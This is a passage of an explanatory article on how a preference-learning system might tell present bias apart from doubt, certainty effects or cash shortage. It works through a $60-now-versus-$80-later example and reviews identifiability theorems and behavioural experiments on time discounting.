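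The learner will also overstate how much the day-30 choice reveals if it considers only people who learn quickly. Suppose it keeps even odds between doubt and bias, but splits the probability of doubt equally between the hazard learner and the confident doubter with a = 5 and b = 50. The confident doubter values the $80 at only $44 on day 30 and will probably take the $60. The probability of doubt after the day-30 choice is now 0.76 if the person waits and 0.41 if they don't, compared with 0.83 and 0.31 before.

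To judge whether the impatience is justified, even a learner that thinks the person very probably doubts the payer has to compare the inferred belief with the person's experience of the payer. For example, the person who saw no broken promises in 90 days of waiting has reason to expect a 91% chance of getting the $80. If the learner infers a much lower figure from their choices, either they started out more suspicious than the learner assumed or they are ignoring good evidence.

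### Which parts existing systems have

None of the works cited here includes all the parts of the combined model.

| Work | Infers tastes | Infers beliefs about what will happen or is the case | Lets beliefs change with experience | Includes present bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Yes | Yes, about which restaurants are open | Yes | Yes |
| Schultheis and colleagues | No, takes them as known | Yes, about hazard | Yes | No |
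| Reddy and colleagues | Yes, after learning beliefs from tasks with known rewards | Yes, about the effects of actions | No | No |
| Wei and colleagues | Yes | Yes, about the effects of actions | No | No |

The restaurant model comes closest, since it lacks only an uncertain hazard. Adding one would be easy for choices between two payments. With ten possible values each for a, b, β, δ and α, and two planner types, there are 200,000 combinations for each utility function. Each combination takes only a line of arithmetic per choice. Longer plans are much harder, because the learner has to solve a planning problem for every combination. Schultheis and colleagues' network took about 50 minutes to train for the investment task. At that speed, trying 200,000 combinations one after another would take 19 years, so a learner would need to solve the planning problems faster or search far fewer combinations.

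## What behaviour alone cannot reveal

If several combinations of tastes, beliefs and biases fit a person's behaviour equally well, a faster computer will not help a preference learner tell which is right. Behaviour depends on a reward function (what the person wants), a belief about what will happen, and a decision procedure, which covers discounting, noise and planning. A learner that is wrong about one of these can still predict the behaviour by being wrong about another. For example, if a person wrongly doubts that the payer will pay, a learner that assumes they trust the payer can make up for the error by setting β, the present-bias parameter, to 0.5.

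Rawat and Rust explain the problem by counting unknowns. Suppose a person faces ten situations with two possible actions in each. Even with unlimited data, the learner would get only ten numbers, the probability of the first action in each situation. The unknowns in the model are 20 rewards, 180 independent beliefs about what happens next, and a discount factor.

### Why simplicity does not help

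Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this does not work here. They call the decision procedure a planner, p, which turns a reward function R into a policy π. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π. Three pairs fit any behaviour at all:

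- The planner maximises reward, and R rewards whatever the person actually does.
- The planner minimises reward, and R penalises whatever the person actually does.
- The planner ignores reward and simply produces the person's behaviour, and R is zero everywhere.

Someone who always takes the $60 might therefore want exactly that, might want anything but that, or might want nothing.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Any pair that fits the behaviour can generate it, so none can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The three pairs above add almost nothing to a description of the behaviour, so they are about as simple as possible. A realistic pair also has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, so it is probably longer. Every pair has a mirror image in which the reward has the opposite sign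 and the planner reverses it again. Describing the mirror image takes only one extra instruction, so we can't use simplicity to tell whether a person wants money or wants to avoid it.

No practical learner considers every possible planner. The restaurant model, for instance, includes only people who pursue their own rewards, with some noise and perhaps hyperbolic discounting. That excludes all three pairs, but Evans and colleagues based the restriction on what they already knew about people, not on the walks. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner always needs some assumption of this kind, which it can't get from observation alone.

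### When the learner already knows the bias

Skalse and Abate show that a problem remains even if the learner knows everything except the reward function. Their learner knows the person's discount function, how noisy the choices are, whether the person is naive or sophisticated, and how the world responds to each action.

Choices follow the Boltzmann model, so the probability of action a in situation s is proportional to e^(αQ(s, a)). Here Q(s, a) is the value, judged from s, of taking the action and of everything the person expects to follow. The probabilities of two actions reveal the difference between their values but not the values themselves. Two reward functions therefore produce the same behaviour exactly when

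Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s),

where Φ(s) is any number that depends only on the situation. Skalse and Abate call this naive or sophisticated potential shaping, depending on how the person plans. They prove that for every reward function and every choice of Φ, a second reward function satisfies the equation, at least in tasks that must end after a limited number of steps.

For example, suppose a trusting person with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 can take $60 now or wait for $80. If they wait, they can receive the money by bank transfer or as a voucher, which is worth $10 less to them. The table shows two reward functions that fit the same choices. Under the second, the person immediately enjoys having something to look forward to, but the money is of little use when it comes.

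| | Money matters | Anticipation matters |
|---|---|---|
| $60 now | 60 | 60 |
| Looking forward to the payment | 0 | 30 |
| Later payment by transfer | 80 | 20 |
| Later payment by voucher | 70 | 10 |
| Value of waiting with β = 0.5 | 0 + 40 = 40 | 30 + 10 = 40 |
| Value of waiting without present bias | 0 + 80 = 80 | 30 + 20 = 50 |

In the equation, Φ is 60 when the later payment arrives and 0 today. In both columns, the person prefers the $60 to waiting by a margin of 20, and the transfer to the voucher by a margin of 10. But an assistant meant to remove the bias needs the last row. If the money matters, the unbiased person would wait, and a device that locks them into waiting leaves them 20 better off. If the anticipation matters, the unbiased person would take the $60, and the same device leaves them 10 worse off.

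This ambiguity is harmless for some purposes. An assistant that only has to predict the person's choices in this situation can use either column. So can one that helps an exponential discounter carry out their plans, because all the reward functions that fit then lead to the same best plan. But those reward functions may lead to different best plans if the assistant changes the discount function, which it has to do to remove present bias.

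Skalse and Abate prove that, in almost every environment, the same behaviour can be consistent with reward functions that have different best plans once the discounting is corrected. Let d₁ be the person's discount function and d₂ the one the assistant wants to use instead. If d₁(1) ≠ d₂(1), then for every reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour under d₁ but a different best plan under exponential discounting with factor d₂(1). This holds in any environment where, roughly, the person's actions affect the chance of reaching at least one later situation before the task ends. For a beta-delta discounter, d₁(1) is βδ, and without the bias it would be δ, so the result applies whenever β is below 1.

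The theorem shows that a misleading reward function exists, but does not show that it is plausible. A learner may reasonably doubt that anyone gets more pleasure from expecting $80 than from receiving it. Such judgements are much harder with exercise, study or time with friends, where nobody knows in advance how enjoyable each step is.

The same arithmetic applies to doubt, since a 50% chance of payment has the same effect on these values as a β of 0.5. With a guarantee, someone who had doubted the payment would wait if the money mattered to them and would still take the $60 if the anticipation mattered. An assistant can offer a guarantee and see what the person does, but it has no comparable way to remove present bias.

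### Finishing a task before the deadline

Economists who study procrastination face a similar problem. Several studies have treated finishing a task close to its deadline as a sign of present bias. But people may also wait because the task is easier on some days than on others. In *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack (2021) asked whether completion dates can be used to distinguish these two reasons.

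In their model, the effort a task would take is drawn independently each day from one distribution, which the researcher does not know. The person sees how much effort the task would take today and compares it with the expected cost of waiting. Suppose three people have two days to complete a form, after which there is a $10 fine. For each of them, 25% of days are easy, 50% are ordinary and 25% are bad. Let δ be 1.

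| Person | Cost on an easy, ordinary or bad day | β | Believed chance of the fine | Day 1: does it if the cost is below | Day 2: does it if the cost is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for a good day | $2, $8 or $20 | 1 | 100% | $7.00 | $10 |
| Present-biased | $1, $4 or $20 | 0.5 | 100% | $2.38 | $5 |
| Doubts the fine | $1, $4 or $20 | 1 | 50% | $3.50 | $5 |

The present-biased person, for instance, treats the $10 fine as if it were $5 on the second day. On the first day, waiting costs them 0.5 × (0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × 10) = $2.38. All three people complete the form on the first day only if it is an easy day, and otherwise on the second day unless it is a bad one. A researcher who sees only the dates would therefore find that each of them has a 25% chance of completing the form on the first day and, if it is still unfinished, a 75% chance on the second. Only the present-biased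 person has a bias that a helper could reduce, and without it they would finish on the first day 75% of the time.

Heidhues and Strack prove that examples like this are always possible. In their model, the probability that a person who has not yet completed the task does so on a given day never falls as the deadline approaches. For any such pattern of daily probabilities, any β, and any δ below 1, some distribution of costs produces that pattern. This holds for both sophisticated and fully naive people, as long as the daily probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1 and there is a penalty for not finishing.

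Researchers can still estimate β by assuming a shape for the distribution of costs, but the assumption may determine the result. Heidhues and Strack simulated a person without present bias who had five days to complete a task. They supposed that a researcher knew the exact completion probabilities, the correct δ, and the true mean and standard deviation of the payoffs. The payoffs were uniformly distributed, and assuming so gave the correct β of 1. Assuming a normal distribution gave 0.82, and assuming an extreme value distribution, which economists often choose because it simplifies the calculations, gave about 0.57. The normal distribution fitted so well that a researcher would have had little reason to suspect an error.

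Collecting more dates does not solve this problem. In another simulation, of a naive person with a true β of 0.9, the estimates eventually moved further from the truth as the number of days grew.

Asking what the person would pay each day to keep the option of doing the task later is more informative. For someone waiting for an easy day, this option loses value quickly as the days run out. Present bias slows this decline. In the original simulation, five days of answers were still compatible with any β from 0.82 to 1.28, even if the researcher knew that δ was 1. Twenty days of answers gave a close estimate of β, but only if the researcher knew δ. Otherwise, even a β of 0.84 remained possible.

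In the model, even a sophisticated present-biased person never wants to commit to an earlier deadline, because it leaves fewer chances of an easy day. Turning down an earlier deadline in a task of this kind is therefore not evidence against present bias.

### Two discount factors that are hard to separate

In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020) try to estimate β and δ from sequences of ordinary choices. They show that without further assumptions any values of β and δ can fit the choices, because the researcher can always find utilities to match. They therefore look for pairs of situations in which an action is equally satisfying now but has different consequences later.

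Margarine is one example. Shoppers tend to stay with the brand they bought last. A rival's current price helps to predict future prices, so it affects how attractive it is to be tied to a brand, but not how much a shopper enjoys the margarine they buy today. If shoppers respond to the rival's price even though their own brand's price is unchanged, they must care about the future, and the size of the response shows how much.

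Each such comparison gives an equation in β and δ. Except in some special cases, only a limited number of pairs (β, δ) satisfy two such equations. In a simple three-period model, only one does.

Estimating that pair is much harder. Abbring and colleagues simulated a three-period problem with a true β of 0.8 and a true δ of 0.5. Their method recovered both from the exact choice probabilities. They then drew 100 data sets from a simulation with a million people. The estimates of βδ were fairly close to 0.4, but the separate estimates of β and δ varied widely along the curve βδ = 0.4.

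A reward one period away has a weight of βδ, so choices about the next period reveal only the product. β and δ have separate effects only when a choice affects rewards at least two periods away, and even then only in one part of the equation. A β of 0.8 with a δ of 0.5 implies mild present bias and a strong, constant preference for earlier rewards. Swapping the two numbers implies strong present bias and a weaker constant preference. An assistant would want to treat these two people differently, but their choices in such data would be hard to tell apart. Abbring and colleagues fitted an exponential model, which assumes no present bias, to the simulated choices and got a δ of 0.40.

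The method also assumes that people are sophisticated and have accurate beliefs about how the world responds to their actions. Abbring and colleagues suggest that researchers should look more directly for changes of plan, or for people willing to restrict their own future choices.

### Fixing beliefs or rewards in advance

Rational expectations, the assumption that people's beliefs are accurate, is attractive because it removes many unknowns. In the example with ten situations, it lets a researcher estimate all 180 transition probabilities from what actually happens. But Rawat and Rust call it a strong assumption, and it rules out in advance the possibility that a person's doubts are mistaken.

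Researchers can instead treat the rewards as known and infer people's beliefs, as in the tennis study that Rawat and Rust describe. But the researchers in that study also had to restrict the form the players' beliefs could take and assume that players choose the serve they believe is best. Knowing the rewards is not enough without an assumption about how people choose, because doubting a promise lowers its value to a person in the same way that present bias does.

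Many economists fix only some of the rewards, by assuming they know the value of one action in every situation. In the table of two reward functions, assuming that waiting brings no pleasure and that the transfer is worth 80 would be enough to choose between them. But if the assumption is wrong, the model will still fit the behaviour perfectly while giving wrong predictions about changed circumstances. Rawat and Rust give an extreme case in which the estimated reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the person chooses it. Much like the planner that gets a reward for whatever the person does, this estimate always fits and is just as uninformative about what the person wants.

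### Watching the person in different environments

Experiments can replace some of these assumptions. Rawat and Rust report a proof by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) that a learner can recover a person's rewards, up to a constant, by observing that person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different effects. The constant does not matter because adding it to every reward leaves the person's preferences unchanged.

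A learner can distinguish the two reward functions in the table by observing enough choices in which the later payment arrives only if a fair coin lands heads. If the money matters, waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 80 = 20. If the anticipation matters, and the coin toss does not reduce it, waiting is worth 30 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 20 = 35. With α at 0.1 per dollar, the person waits about 2% of the time in the first case and 8% in the second.

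The coin toss still can't separate doubt from bias. It can show that waiting brings no pleasure in itself and that the promised payment is worth $40 today. That $40 is the product of the present-bias factor β, the person's estimate of the chance that the payer will honour the promise, and the value of the money on arrival. The toss halves this product whatever the three factors are.

The method also requires the person to have the same tastes in both environments and to know how each works. Someone who distrusts the payer may also distrust the payer's coin. As Skalse and Abate note, Cao and colleagues assume exponential discounting, so their proof does not cover people with present bias.

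Another option is to compare people who plan different distances ahead. Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 result by Yao and colleagues that observing experts with different planning horizons identifies both the rewards and the discount factors. The learner must assume that the experts want the same things, which is easier to justify for pilots landing the same aircraft than for people deciding how to spend $60.

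### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

If a person makes the same kinds of mistake in many tasks, a learner might work out the pattern for itself. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. They trained a neural network to plan like simulated people with various biases, and used it to infer what those people wanted.

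Armstrong and Mindermann's result means such a network needs outside information, because otherwise it could attribute all of the person's behaviour to the planner and none to the reward. Shah and colleagues considered two sources. The learner could know the rewards in some of the tasks, as in Reddy and colleagues' method for learning false beliefs, or it could assume the person plans nearly optimally.

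In the tests, learning the planner could lead to better inferences about rewards than assuming the wrong bias, but a neural network only approximates planning, and the resulting errors far outweighed the gain. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, learners would need to combine data with existing knowledge of human biases. The tests are now seven years old, so the size of these errors may have changed, but a learner with a better network would still need that knowledge.

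### Having the right model of the bias

With the right model, a bias can make a person's wishes easier to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of a driver approaching a slower car. A driver who plans well ahead may make the same manoeuvre whether or not they like to go fast. But a short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the wrong side if they like speed and stays behind if they don't care about it, so their behaviour reveals the preference.

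Chan and colleagues simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including hyperbolic discounting, excessive optimism and random error, acting in 20 small, randomly generated worlds. A learner given the exact form of the irrationality inferred which of 64 reward functions each person had. With enough data and the right degree of irrationality, seven of the eight kinds could be more informative about the reward function than perfect rationality.

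This does not contradict Skalse and Abate. In the random worlds, only three situations carried any reward and the learner knew which ones, so there could be no hidden reward such as the pleasure of anticipation. The learner also knew whether the person's problem was a false belief or a bias, which is uncertain in the $60 choice.

Inferring a person's preferences with the wrong model of how they choose can be worse than not inferring them at all. When Chan and colleagues' learner modelled a systematically irrational person as rational with random errors, its final estimates were sometimes less accurate than its initial estimate.

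The running example shows how this can happen. Suppose a learner considers it equally likely that the later payment is worth $80 or $50 to a person on arrival. It is in fact worth $80, but the person has a β of 0.5 and takes the $60 three times in a row. With α at 0.1 per dollar, a learner that allows only for random error lowers the probability of $80 from 50% to 0.4%, and more such choices would make it even more confident in $50. A learner that knew the correct β would lower the probability of $80 only slightly, to 43%.

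Chan and colleagues found that a learner did better with a roughly correct model of a person's irrationality than by assuming random error. The model needed the right type of irrationality, but not its exact strength. In the $60 choice, the difficulty is identifying the type. A learner that mistakes doubt for bias may get the strength exactly right and still offer the wrong help.

### Watching someone who is still learning

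A person's false belief may also disappear with experience, so a learner could wait until it does. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied how much choices reveal about preferences while the person is still gaining experience. Their example is a film service whose user is still discovering which films they like.

What an observer can learn about a person's preferences depends on how the person ends up choosing. If the person's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, which is the usual definition of successful learning in this field, the observer can learn which option is best, but not necessarily how much better it is than the others. Someone who always watches thrillers may hate everything else or like everything equally, and their choices fit both possibilities.

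An observer can learn more from a person who sometimes makes mistakes. If the person's estimates become accurate over time but their choices remain somewhat noisy, as in the Boltzmann model, the observer can infer how much they value each option, up to a constant, from how often they choose it. If the person learns fast enough, the observer's average error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of choices, so a hundred times as many choices reduce it to about a tenth. The guarantee is weaker for options the person rarely chooses, because the observer has little evidence about them.

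Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the person does not discount the future, so their results do not cover present bias. Someone who wrongly doubts a reliable payer could eventually learn to trust them through experience, but a person who always takes the $60 may never find out that the $80 would have come. Experience would not change the choices of someone who already trusts the payer but has a β of 0.5, and who will usually take the $60 however long the learner watches.

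## Questions and experiments that separate risk from bias

Just watching a person take the $60 may never reveal why they do it. Researchers have also asked people how likely they think the later payment is, and have changed how risky the payments are, how soon the early one arrives, and what the person is choosing between. The results also complicate the problem, because they suggest that some people judge a risk correctly but give too much weight to certainty.

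### Asking how likely the payment is

In *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, Takahashi, Ikeda and Hasegawa gave 31 students in Tokyo choices about hypothetical money. The students first chose between 1,000 yen after a delay and smaller amounts immediately, with delays from a week to 25 years. Next they chose between a chance of 1,000 yen and smaller amounts for certain. Finally, they stated as a percentage how sure they had been of getting the delayed money.

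The stated probabilities fell hyperbolically with delay, as Sozou's account requires. Students whose stated probabilities fell faster also tended to discount more steeply, with a rank correlation of 0.47. We would expect this correlation if doubt causes some of the discounting.

However, the stated probabilities don't fit the choices well. The typical student valued a gamble at about its expected value. If such a student had no time preference, the value they put on delayed money would fall as fast as their stated probability of receiving it, and any dislike of waiting would make it fall faster. But for 16 of the 26 students with usable answers to both sets of questions, the value fell more slowly. The curves fitted to one student's answers imply a 39% chance of receiving money due in a week, yet this student valued 1,000 yen in a week at about 998 yen, and would have valued an explicit 39%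 chance of 1,000 yen at about 25 yen.

The students may have ignored their doubts while choosing and thought of them only when asked. They also had no actual payer to form beliefs about. A preference learner should therefore treat a stated probability as imperfect evidence of the belief behind a choice.

Takahashi and colleagues suggest using these answers to compare the delayed reward with an immediate gamble at the same odds. Suppose a person values the promise of $80 in ten days at $40 and says it has a 50% chance of being kept. If they also value a coin toss for $80 today at $40, their doubt explains the whole discount. If they say the chance is 90%, and value a 90% chance of $80 today at $70, the $30 difference between the two values needs another explanation, such as present bias. The comparison allows for any dislike of gambling, since that affects both values, but it depends on an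 honest and accurate answer about the probability.

### Making both payments uncertain

Another approach avoids asking about beliefs. Suppose a coin toss today decides whether the person is paid, whichever payment they choose. This halves the value of both options. The doubter now compares $30 with $20, and so does a trusting person with a β of 0.5. Both should still choose the early payment.

*Temptation* (Reddinger, 2025) describes a 1995 experiment by Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma with hypothetical money. When payment was certain, 82% of participants preferred $50 immediately to $55 in four weeks, but only 37% preferred the $50 when both dates were 26 weeks later. When each payment had a 50% chance, the figures were 39% and 33%. The risk removed most of the extra appeal of immediate payment. Neither doubt about later payment nor beta-delta discounting predicts this if people maximise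 expected utility.

In *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, Andreoni and Sprenger (2012) tested the effect of risk with real payments. They asked 80 students in San Diego to divide 100 tokens between a payment in one week and another four or eight weeks after that. A token was worth 20 cents at the later date and between 14 and 20 cents at the earlier one. Right after the last decision, rolls of a ten-sided die settled whether each payment would be sent. Expected utility theory predicts that halving the chances of both payments won't change how people divide the tokens, because only the ratio of the two chances matters.

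| Chances of the sooner and later payments | Same chances halved | Difference that certainty made |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 100% | 50% and 50% | 85% of students divided their tokens differently at least once |
| 100% and 80% | 50% and 40% | Students gave the sooner payment 15 percentage points more of their budget |
| 80% and 100% | 40% and 50% | Students gave the sooner payment 16 percentage points less of their budget |

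Present bias can't explain these differences, because every payment was at least a week away. The students also favored the later payment when only it was certain, about as strongly as they favored the earlier one when only that was certain. When neither payment was certain, they behaved much as expected utility theory predicts.

In everyday choices, an immediate payment is often the only certain one. Andreoni and Sprenger therefore suggest that certainty, not temptation, may cause much of what researchers have measured as present bias for money.

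### Correct beliefs and too much weight on certainty

Yoram Halevy argued in 2008 that the certainty effect could make a person look like a hyperbolic discounter. Thomas Epper, Helga Fehr-Duda and Adrian Bruhin made a similar argument in 2011. In this account, the person knows the true chance p of being paid but gives it a weight π(p), which is 1 for a sure thing and drops sharply as soon as there is any risk.

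For example, suppose a person has no time preference and correctly believes that a payer has a constant hazard rate of 1% a day. The $80 then has a 90% chance of arriving. Suppose also that the person uses the weights

π(p) = exp(−√(−ln p)),

which is one case of a formula proposed by the economist Drazen Prelec. A 90% chance then counts as about 73%, and a 50% chance as 43%. The person multiplies each payment by the weight of its chance.

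| Offer | Value of the $60 | Value of the $80 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 today or $80 in ten days | $60.00 | $58.30 | $60 |
| $60 in 30 days or $80 in 40 days | $34.70 | $42.50 | $80 |
| $60 today or $80 in ten days, if a coin lands heads | $26.10 | $32.80 | $80 |

In the first two rows, this person chooses as a hyperbolic discounter would, and the dated-pair and fresh-pair tests would also classify them as present-biased. The coin toss distinguishes them from a hyperbolic discounter because it makes the $60 uncertain too. The person's belief is accurate, so better information about the payer would not help them.

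Andreoni and Sprenger doubt that probability weighting is the right description. If the weight depends only on the chance, their students should have divided their tokens the same way whether both payments were certain or both had a 50% chance. Halevy's version, in which the weight also depends on the date, could produce a difference, but always in the same direction. But certainty led the students to put more money on the sooner date when interest was lowest and less when it was high. Andreoni and Sprenger think people may like certainty for its own sake.

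Hedging may also explain part of this result. The die rolls for the two payments were independent, so when each payment had a 50% chance, splitting the tokens between the two dates cut the chance of getting nothing for the tokens from 50% to 25%. The students put every token on one date in 81% of decisions when both payments were certain, but in 26% when both had a 50% chance.

### Present bias when a choice is certain to count

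If risk weakens the attraction of an immediate reward, ordinary experiments may underestimate present bias. Participants usually make many decisions, and the researcher carries out only one, picked at random. Reddinger tested for this effect by varying the chance that a decision would be carried out.

The participants, online workers, had to divide 360 small counting tasks between two Wednesdays a week apart. They chose a division on the Monday before the first Wednesday and again on that Wednesday. A present-biased worker would put off more of the work on Wednesday than they had planned to on Monday. Pay did not depend on how they divided the tasks, so doubts about being paid are unlikely to explain such a change. The table shows the estimates from the September 2025 version of the paper, which replaces earlier versions.

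| Chance that a choice made on Wednesday counted | Estimated β | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.895 | 0.058 |
| 20% | 0.775 | 0.128 |
| 50% | 0.336 | 0.213 |
| 100% | 0.281 | 0.190 |

At a β of 0.281, a task today weighs 3.6 times as much as one next week. The estimate is imprecise, but even the upper end of its 95% confidence interval, about 0.65, is well below the 0.895 from the usual method.

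Most of the change came as the chance that a choice would count rose from 20% to 50%, and Reddinger found no significant difference between 50% and 100%. A special attraction to certainty does not explain this well, because it would produce the largest change between 50% and 100%. Perhaps workers did not think hard about a choice that would probably never count. Under either explanation, researchers who pay for one decision in ten may be measuring a milder bias than people have in daily life, where every choice counts. If the same is true of money, a β of 0.5 is less unusual than earlier averages suggest.

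This also limits what the coin toss can show. If the person waits once both payments are uncertain, doubt alone is a poor explanation of why they took the $60 before. But they could have taken it because it was certain, or because they have a present bias that risk weakens.

### Paying at once or in the evening

A few hours' delay can also make a difference. In *How soon is now?*, Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela (2020) studied 494 adults from two poor neighbourhoods of Nairobi. Participants divided sums of 400 or 600 Kenyan shillings (about $4 or $6) between an earlier and a later date, at interest rates from 10% to 300%. These were large amounts for people whose median spending was 146 shillings a day. Every payment went to the participant's phone through M-Pesa, Kenya's mobile money service.

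In one group, same-day payments arrived around the time the session ended, and participants could turn them into cash at a shop across the street. In the other group, payments arrived by six in the evening, at least four hours after the session.

| Group | Share put on the earlier date when it was today | Share put on the earlier date when it was two or four weeks away |
|---|---|---|
| Paid at once | 47.7% | 44.9% |
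| Paid in the evening | 43.6% | 42.9% |

Balakrishnan and colleagues estimate a β between 0.90 and 0.92 for the group paid immediately. In the evening group, participants discounted later payments by less than 1% relative to same-day ones. This effect of payment timing may explain some conflicting results in earlier work. Balakrishnan and colleagues compare eight experiments, including their own, that used this method with money. In five, the earliest payment came after a short delay or may have, and only one of those found present bias. Two of the three with immediate payments found substantial present bias.

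A doubt that grows steadily with time can't explain such a sharp change. Even at a hazard rate of 7% a day, high enough to explain the $60 choice, a four-hour wait lowers the chance of payment by only about one percentage point. A person who trusts only money they already have is harder to rule out. To them, a payment this evening is as doubtful as one next month, so they would favour the earlier date only when it meant immediate payment.

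The participants had good reason to trust the laboratory, because it had paid all of them through M-Pesa before. When Balakrishnan and colleagues asked whether both payments would arrive on time, 98% said yes. But someone who was only 90% sure could honestly say yes too, and a 10% doubt about every payment not yet received has the same effect as a β of 0.9. The same problem affects a survey by Andreoni and Sprenger in which all 80 students said they expected to be paid, and asking for a percentage would have revealed more in both cases.

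Overweighting certainty could also produce the Kenyan result, since only the immediate payment was completely safe. The experiment is good evidence against a steadily growing hazard, but weaker evidence for present bias over the other explanations.

### Choosing work instead of money

Researchers can use work tasks to study immediate effort while keeping the payment date fixed. In *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money* (2026), Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues asked online participants to do typing tasks over three days. Each day, participants chose how much to do that day and on any remaining days, at several rates of pay. All the money arrived on the third day.

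This design separates present bias about effort from present bias about money. On any given day, the researchers could detect bias about effort by comparing how much work participants chose for that day with how much they chose for later. They could detect bias about money by comparing decisions made on the first two days, when the pay was still in the future, with those made on the third, when it was due that day.

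Participants chose about 14% more tasks for a future day than for the present one. The estimated β was 0.70 for effort and 0.95 for money, and only the effort estimate differed significantly from 1. When Cerrone and colleagues assumed no other discounting over the three days, the estimates were 0.79 and 1.09, and the conclusion was the same.

Doubt about being paid is a poor explanation of these results. A participant who feared not being paid would have had less reason to work on any day, so the fear would not have led them to postpone work. If the fear eased as payday approached, it would also have affected the estimate for money.

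The contrast between effort and money may still be overstated. The payments arrived in the evening of the third day, after participants had made their choices. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that a delay until evening removed nearly all present bias about money, so their results would predict a β close to 1. The sample was also small. Cerrone and colleagues recruited 138 people but based their main estimates on 80, because some dropped out or had missing answers, and they excluded others whose answers never varied or were often inconsistent.

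A preference learner should be careful about applying an estimate of β from one kind of choice to another. Someone who keeps putting off exercise may have no trouble waiting for $80. Present bias about effort and about money may still be related, since participants with more of one also tended to have more of the other (rank correlation 0.75). But the researchers estimated both from the same 45 answers per person, so shared errors could account for part of this correlation.

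### Checking whether the person is short of cash

A person may also take the $60 because they need it now. Dean and Sautmann (2020), in *Credit Constraints and the Measurement of Time Preferences*, argue that choices between dated payments often reflect people's finances more than their patience.

In one example, two people can borrow and save without interest. Each has an income of 3 now and 3 later, and their satisfaction at each date is the logarithm of what they spend. One values the future as much as the present and spends 3 at each date. The other values the future half as much as the present and spends 4 now and 2 later. Each has adjusted their spending until a little extra money is worth the same to them at either date. So if an experimenter offers them a small sum now or a slightly larger one later, both will wait, although one is much less patient.

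Most poor households can't borrow so freely. If borrowing costs a household more when it has less money, its choices will depend on how short of cash it is that week. Dean and Sautmann tested this with 1,013 households in Mali over three consecutive weeks. Participants chose between various amounts immediately and 300 West African francs (about $0.60) a week later. The same household was more willing to wait after its income rose, and less willing after an unexpected expense. Willingness to wait also rose with savings. Such changes can make a household break a plan, as in the Nigerian study. They can also lead a present-biased household to keep its plan, which hides the bias.

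In Nairobi, by contrast, Balakrishnan and colleagues found no significant link between time preferences and a shortage of cash. Most participants with substantial savings still chose at least once to receive some money early when waiting four weeks would have more than doubled it. If they had treated the payments like the rest of their finances, they could have lived on their savings and waited. Dean and Sautmann count five other studies that found a link between time preferences and people's finances and three that did not. Dean and Sautmann's weekly data may have picked up changes that a single comparison between richer and poorer people would miss.

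An assistant with access to someone's bank balance could check whether they take early payments mainly when money is short. It could also offer an interest-free loan of $60 to a person who agrees to wait, repayable on day ten even if the payer defaults. Someone who trusts the payer but has a bill to pay would accept, because the loan covers the bill. Someone who thinks the $80 has a 50% chance of arriving would refuse, because the loan and its repayment cancel out and leave a promise worth $40. But a trusting person with a β of 0.5 would also accept, because they value $60 now plus a net $20 in ten days at $70. The loan can therefore distinguish doubt from a shortage of cash, but not a shortage of cash from present bias.

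### Showing how each option turns out

An offer of $80 in ten days leaves the person to guess whether the money will arrive. A question that includes the outcome removes the guess. Marklund and Van Roy study questions of this kind in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, where a person compares two short records of what a robot did. In their model, the person gives each record the score

r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_(T−1), a_(T−1)) + V(s_T).

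Here r is the reward for each action in the record, and V is the future value the person expects from the situation at the end of the record. The higher a record's score relative to the other's, the more likely the person is to choose it. The person's beliefs about the world affect only V, so a learner that estimates r and V separately can keep the person's goals and discard their mistaken expectations.

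Suppose a person wants a robot to reach treasure on the right-hand side of a grid, and wrongly believes that the robot can leave through the left wall and reappear on the right. They will like a record that ends at the left wall. A learner without V might conclude that the person wants the robot to be at that wall, while a learner with V can attribute the choice to what the person expects to happen next.

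Marklund and Van Roy tested this using simulated people and a 25-square grid. With records only three squares long, the learner needed about 15,000 choices to reduce its error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster when both records ended in the same square, because V then cancels out and only the rewards along the way affect the choice.

They also prove that any r and V that reproduce all of a person's preferences between records will include an r that ranks complete futures correctly. The proof needs two assumptions:

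- The person ranks complete futures by adding up rewards, with no discounting in the limit.
- The person judges each record by the future they imagine following it. They imagine every future with the same fixed beliefs, under which the starting point has no effect on the long run.

We can apply the same approach to the $60 choice with three short stories. The table shows what each is worth today to the hazard learner and to a trusting person with a β of 0.5.

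| Story | Hazard learner | Present-biased person |
|---|---|---|
| You get $60 today | $60 | $60 |
| You turn down the $60, and the story stops there | $40 | $40 |
| You turn down the $60 and get $80 in ten days | $80 | $40 |

The difference between the last two rows measures doubt about the outcome. The hazard learner would wait if they knew the outcome, while the present-biased person already expected it.

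A learner using Marklund and Van Roy's own model would misinterpret the present-biased person, because the model has no discounting. If someone prefers $60 today to $80 that will definitely arrive later, the learner can only conclude that they value $60 more than $80. Correcting this would require adding a discount function, which the proof does not cover. The model also assumes fixed beliefs, although Marklund and Van Roy suggest an extension in which people update their beliefs as they watch. Finally, the person has to accept the premise of the question, and someone who distrusts the payer may still doubt that the $80 will arrive even when told that it will.

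### Which results to expect from each person

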